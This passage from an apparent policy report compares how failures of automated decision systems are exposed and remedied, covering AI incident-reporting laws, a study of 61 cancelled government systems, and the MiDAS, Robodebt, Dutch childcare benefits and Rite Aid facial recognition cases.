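The Illinois and New York laws take effect in 2027, and the EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems will have little practical effect before the high-risk rules begin that December. According to Levi and colleagues, the 72-hour reporting period in Illinois starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. So a developer that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one. The short deadline helps more with correcting known problems than with finding unknown ones.

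These reports could explain more than a news story can. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models required an account of the events leading to an incident and an analysis of its root cause. But outsiders may never see the reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure, and that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

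The reporting duties also cover few of the harms people have suffered so far. The state laws concern catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of companies. The EU's rules are broader, but the AI Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so a government that built a system like Robodebt today might not have to file an AI incident report when it went wrong.

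### Audit reports, court judgments and inquiries

An audit report usually has more technical detail than a news story, but it covers only what the auditor had permission and time to examine. Many reports stay confidential, and weak enforcement can leave some unpublished even where the law requires publication, as with audits of hiring tools in New York City.

Court judgments rest on evidence that both sides could challenge, but the judgments leave out people who can't afford to sue or don't know that a computer made the decision. Many cases also settle before a judge rules on what happened. A court can also repeat an agency's mistake. Until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the tax authority's harsh treatment of parents who had received childcare benefits. Anyone who relied on those judgments would have concluded that the parents were in the wrong.

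Official inquiries can produce the fullest account because many can compel witnesses and demand internal documents. They are also slow, expensive and rare. Australia's inquiry into Robodebt had a budget of about A$30 million and began almost three years after the government stopped using the averaging method. Governments rarely hold inquiries into small failures, so the inquiry record consists almost entirely of scandals.

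### A study of 61 cancelled government systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) from the Data Justice Lab looked at systems that governments had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They found 61 cases, of which 33 were in North America, 21 in Europe including the UK, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. They then studied 12 in detail and interviewed 23 people.

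Most cancellations had several causes, so the figures below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
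| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

Governments cancelled 31 of 43 systems (72%) after putting them into use, when the systems could already have harmed people. They cancelled only three during early development and nine after a pilot. These figures exclude 18 bans or moratoriums adopted in advance, mostly on facial recognition. In one of the better examples, the German state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an independent review of a predictive policing system during a trial and decided not to adopt it.

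Official reviewers, including inspectors general, privacy commissioners and a Polish audit office, played a part in 12 cases, half as many as the media. The researchers relied partly on news searches, which would more easily find cases that journalists had covered, so the gap doesn't prove that journalists are better at finding faults. Almost every case with a critical official review also had critical media coverage, which makes it hard to separate the two.

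The study has no comparison group of systems that governments kept, so it can't show what share of government systems fail, or whether the cancelled ones were worse than the rest. The main research also ended in September 2020, before governments began to use chatbots widely. A cancellation isn't necessarily an accountability failure, since a city that tests a tool, finds that it doesn't work and drops it has done what it should.

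### Four cases compared

Michigan's unemployment-fraud system (MiDAS), Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Rite Aid's facial recognition all have official records detailed enough to compare. In the table, a fault counts as exposed once someone has publicly described it in enough detail for an authority to act.

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
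| Technology | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Harsh law applied by officials, plus a machine-learning risk model | Machine learning |
| Where the fault entered | Design | Policy design, before Cabinet approval | Legislation, then choice of data and use | Procurement, then use |
| Who had power to audit | State auditor general; US Department of Labor | Ombudsman; auditor-general; information commissioner | Court of Audit; data protection authority; ombudsman | The company; the FTC |
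| Who exposed it | Claimants and their lawyers | Recipients, campaigners and journalists | Ombudsman, then journalists and members of parliament | Reuters |
| Launch to exposure | About 18 months | About 18 months | About 4 years from the start of the risk model | Nearly 8 years |
| Exposure to end of the practice | Some months | Nearly 3 years | About 2 years | Almost immediate |
| People affected | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | About 433,000 people | At least 26,000 parents | Unknown; thousands of false matches |
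| Main remedy | About $21 million in refunds; $20 million settlement | Debts cancelled and refunded; A$587 million in compensation | At least €30,000 per recognised parent | Five-year ban; deletion of images and algorithms |

MiDAS and Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Both spread a person's income evenly over a period, then accused the person of hiding the difference between the averaged amounts and what they had reported. Suppose an Australian earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job and then correctly reported no income while on benefits. Robodebt divided the year's A$26,000 by 26 and assumed the person had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The agency then demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise, which might mean finding payslips from several years earlier. Working out one case by hand for someone with irregular work would have revealed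 the error.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched its MiDAS software in October 2013. When the software found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without human review. The penalty could be four times the sum in dispute, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

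Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings later that year. The state auditor general didn't publish audits of the agency's work until 2016. In 2017 the agency finished its own review of about 62,800 cases. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which staff had taken some part. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is still too high for the agency to claim that it was supervising its software.

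The victims then had to establish that they could seek damages from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights. Michigan's Supreme Court did not rule in their favor until 2022, and the $20 million settlement followed that year.

### Robodebt and the ombudsman who cleared it

Robodebt shows that an official review doesn't prove a system has been properly checked. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging might not comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging or the legal problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating after public criticism in late 2016. The Ombudsman could ask for documents, had no financial tie to the agency and acted within months. In April 2017 the office concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law, and the agency resumed the scheme after having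 paused it for improvements.

The Ombudsman had relied on misleading information. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a senior official intentionally misled the investigation, and another official misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The government stopped basing debts on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful.

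The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme criticised the Ombudsman's office, the information commissioner and two other bodies. In a passage quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), it deplored "the ineffectiveness of what one might consider institutional checks and balances". Its report (2023) recommended a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman, a stronger power for the Ombudsman to obtain information, and a body that could audit automated decisions for fairness as well as technical faults. The government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle but promised only to consider the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

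*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate robodebt debts and pursued about 381,000 people for almost A$752 million of it. Compensation took much longer than the refunds. A first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the government agreed to pay another A$475 million after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and that the Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each.

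### The Dutch benefits scandal and the limits of blaming the algorithm

Dutch parents received childcare benefits in advance. If they couldn't prove they had paid their share of the costs, the tax authority could demand a whole year's benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small shortfall. From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk model, trained on earlier cases, to select applications for officials to check. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality as a risk indicator had been discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

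An audit of the model alone could have found the discrimination but would have missed the rule that turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, because that rule came from how officials and judges applied the law. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal concluded in December 2020 that legislators, ministers, the tax authority and the administrative courts had all contributed. The government resigned collectively the next month, which didn't establish how much each institution was responsible for.

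The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of a group of about 200 families as early as August 2017 and recommended compensation. The authority was slow to act, and it took persistent reporting by RTL Nieuws and Trouw, and questions from members of parliament, to show how many more families were affected. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model raised similar concerns about the treatment of immigrants, but it was a separate system run by the city.

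### Rite Aid and the test that nobody ran

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. The FTC's complaint of December 2023 describes failures that an ordinary procurement check could have caught. The company allegedly didn't test the software's accuracy before using it or ask its vendors for test results, and one vendor's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy. Staff added blurry pictures from security cameras and phones to the system. Over five days, a single picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country.

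Rite Aid employees followed, searched or publicly accused customers because of false alerts. The FTC said that wrong matches were more likely in areas where most residents were Black or Asian. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said the programme was a pilot in a limited number of shops. It had ended the programme around the time of Reuters' investigation in July 2020, more than three years before the FTC acted.

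The FTC's order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company must also delete the images and any algorithms it developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. Customers received no compensation, and most would never have learned why an employee had followed them.

### Can these cases be compared at all?

There are good reasons to doubt that accountability failures can be compared directly. A false accusation in a shop is a different harm from a debt that forces a family out of its home. Courts in Michigan and Australia hear class actions for damages, while the Dutch government set up a compensation scheme. The findings also rest on different standards of proof. The FTC never had to prove the allegations in its complaint at trial. The Dutch committee reached a political judgement. Australia's anti-corruption commission decided on the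 balance of probabilities, and it referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

These objections rule out some comparisons. The number of people affected isn't a valid basis for ranking the cases, because a wrong fraud finding, a debt notice and a false match are different kinds of harm. Neither are the sums of money, which depend on local law and on how well the victims organised. It would also be unfair to call one organisation more culpable than another when the findings about one came from sworn testimony and the findings about the other came from a settlement.

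The field for the stage at which the fault entered is less reliable than it looks, because most failures have more than one cause. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assigned one main type of failure to each of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. The agreement score was 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. That is below the usual threshold for firm conclusions. Two people could easily disagree about Rite Aid too, because the company bought the software carelessly and used it badly. It is safer to list every stage at which someone could have stopped the harm.

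Dates are more reliable for comparison, provided that everyone measures between the same events. The four years for the Dutch case run from the start of the risk model. Counting from 2005, when the benefit law was passed, would make it twelve years, longer than Rite Aid's eight. Anyone who publishes a duration should therefore state which events it runs between. The time from exposure to the end of the practice is more useful for judging how quickly a failure was corrected, which took months in Michigan and years in Australia.

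Four other fields also survive, because they don't depend on how serious the harm was or how a legal system assigns guilt:

- whether the system used fixed rules or machine learning
- what kind of person or body exposed the fault
- whether an official body had examined the system earlier, and what it had concluded
- what form the remedy took, such as a refund, compensation, a ban or a change in the law

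Even these fields can't show how often each kind of auditor succeeds, because all four cases became scandals. A fault that an internal auditor fixes before launch never reaches a table like this one, so the "who exposed it" row isn't evidence that official auditors rarely find anything. But a single case can disprove a general claim. Robodebt shows that a system can be unsafe even after an independent official has reviewed it. Together with MiDAS, it also shows that an audit programme limited to machine learning would miss some of the most harmful systems governments have used.
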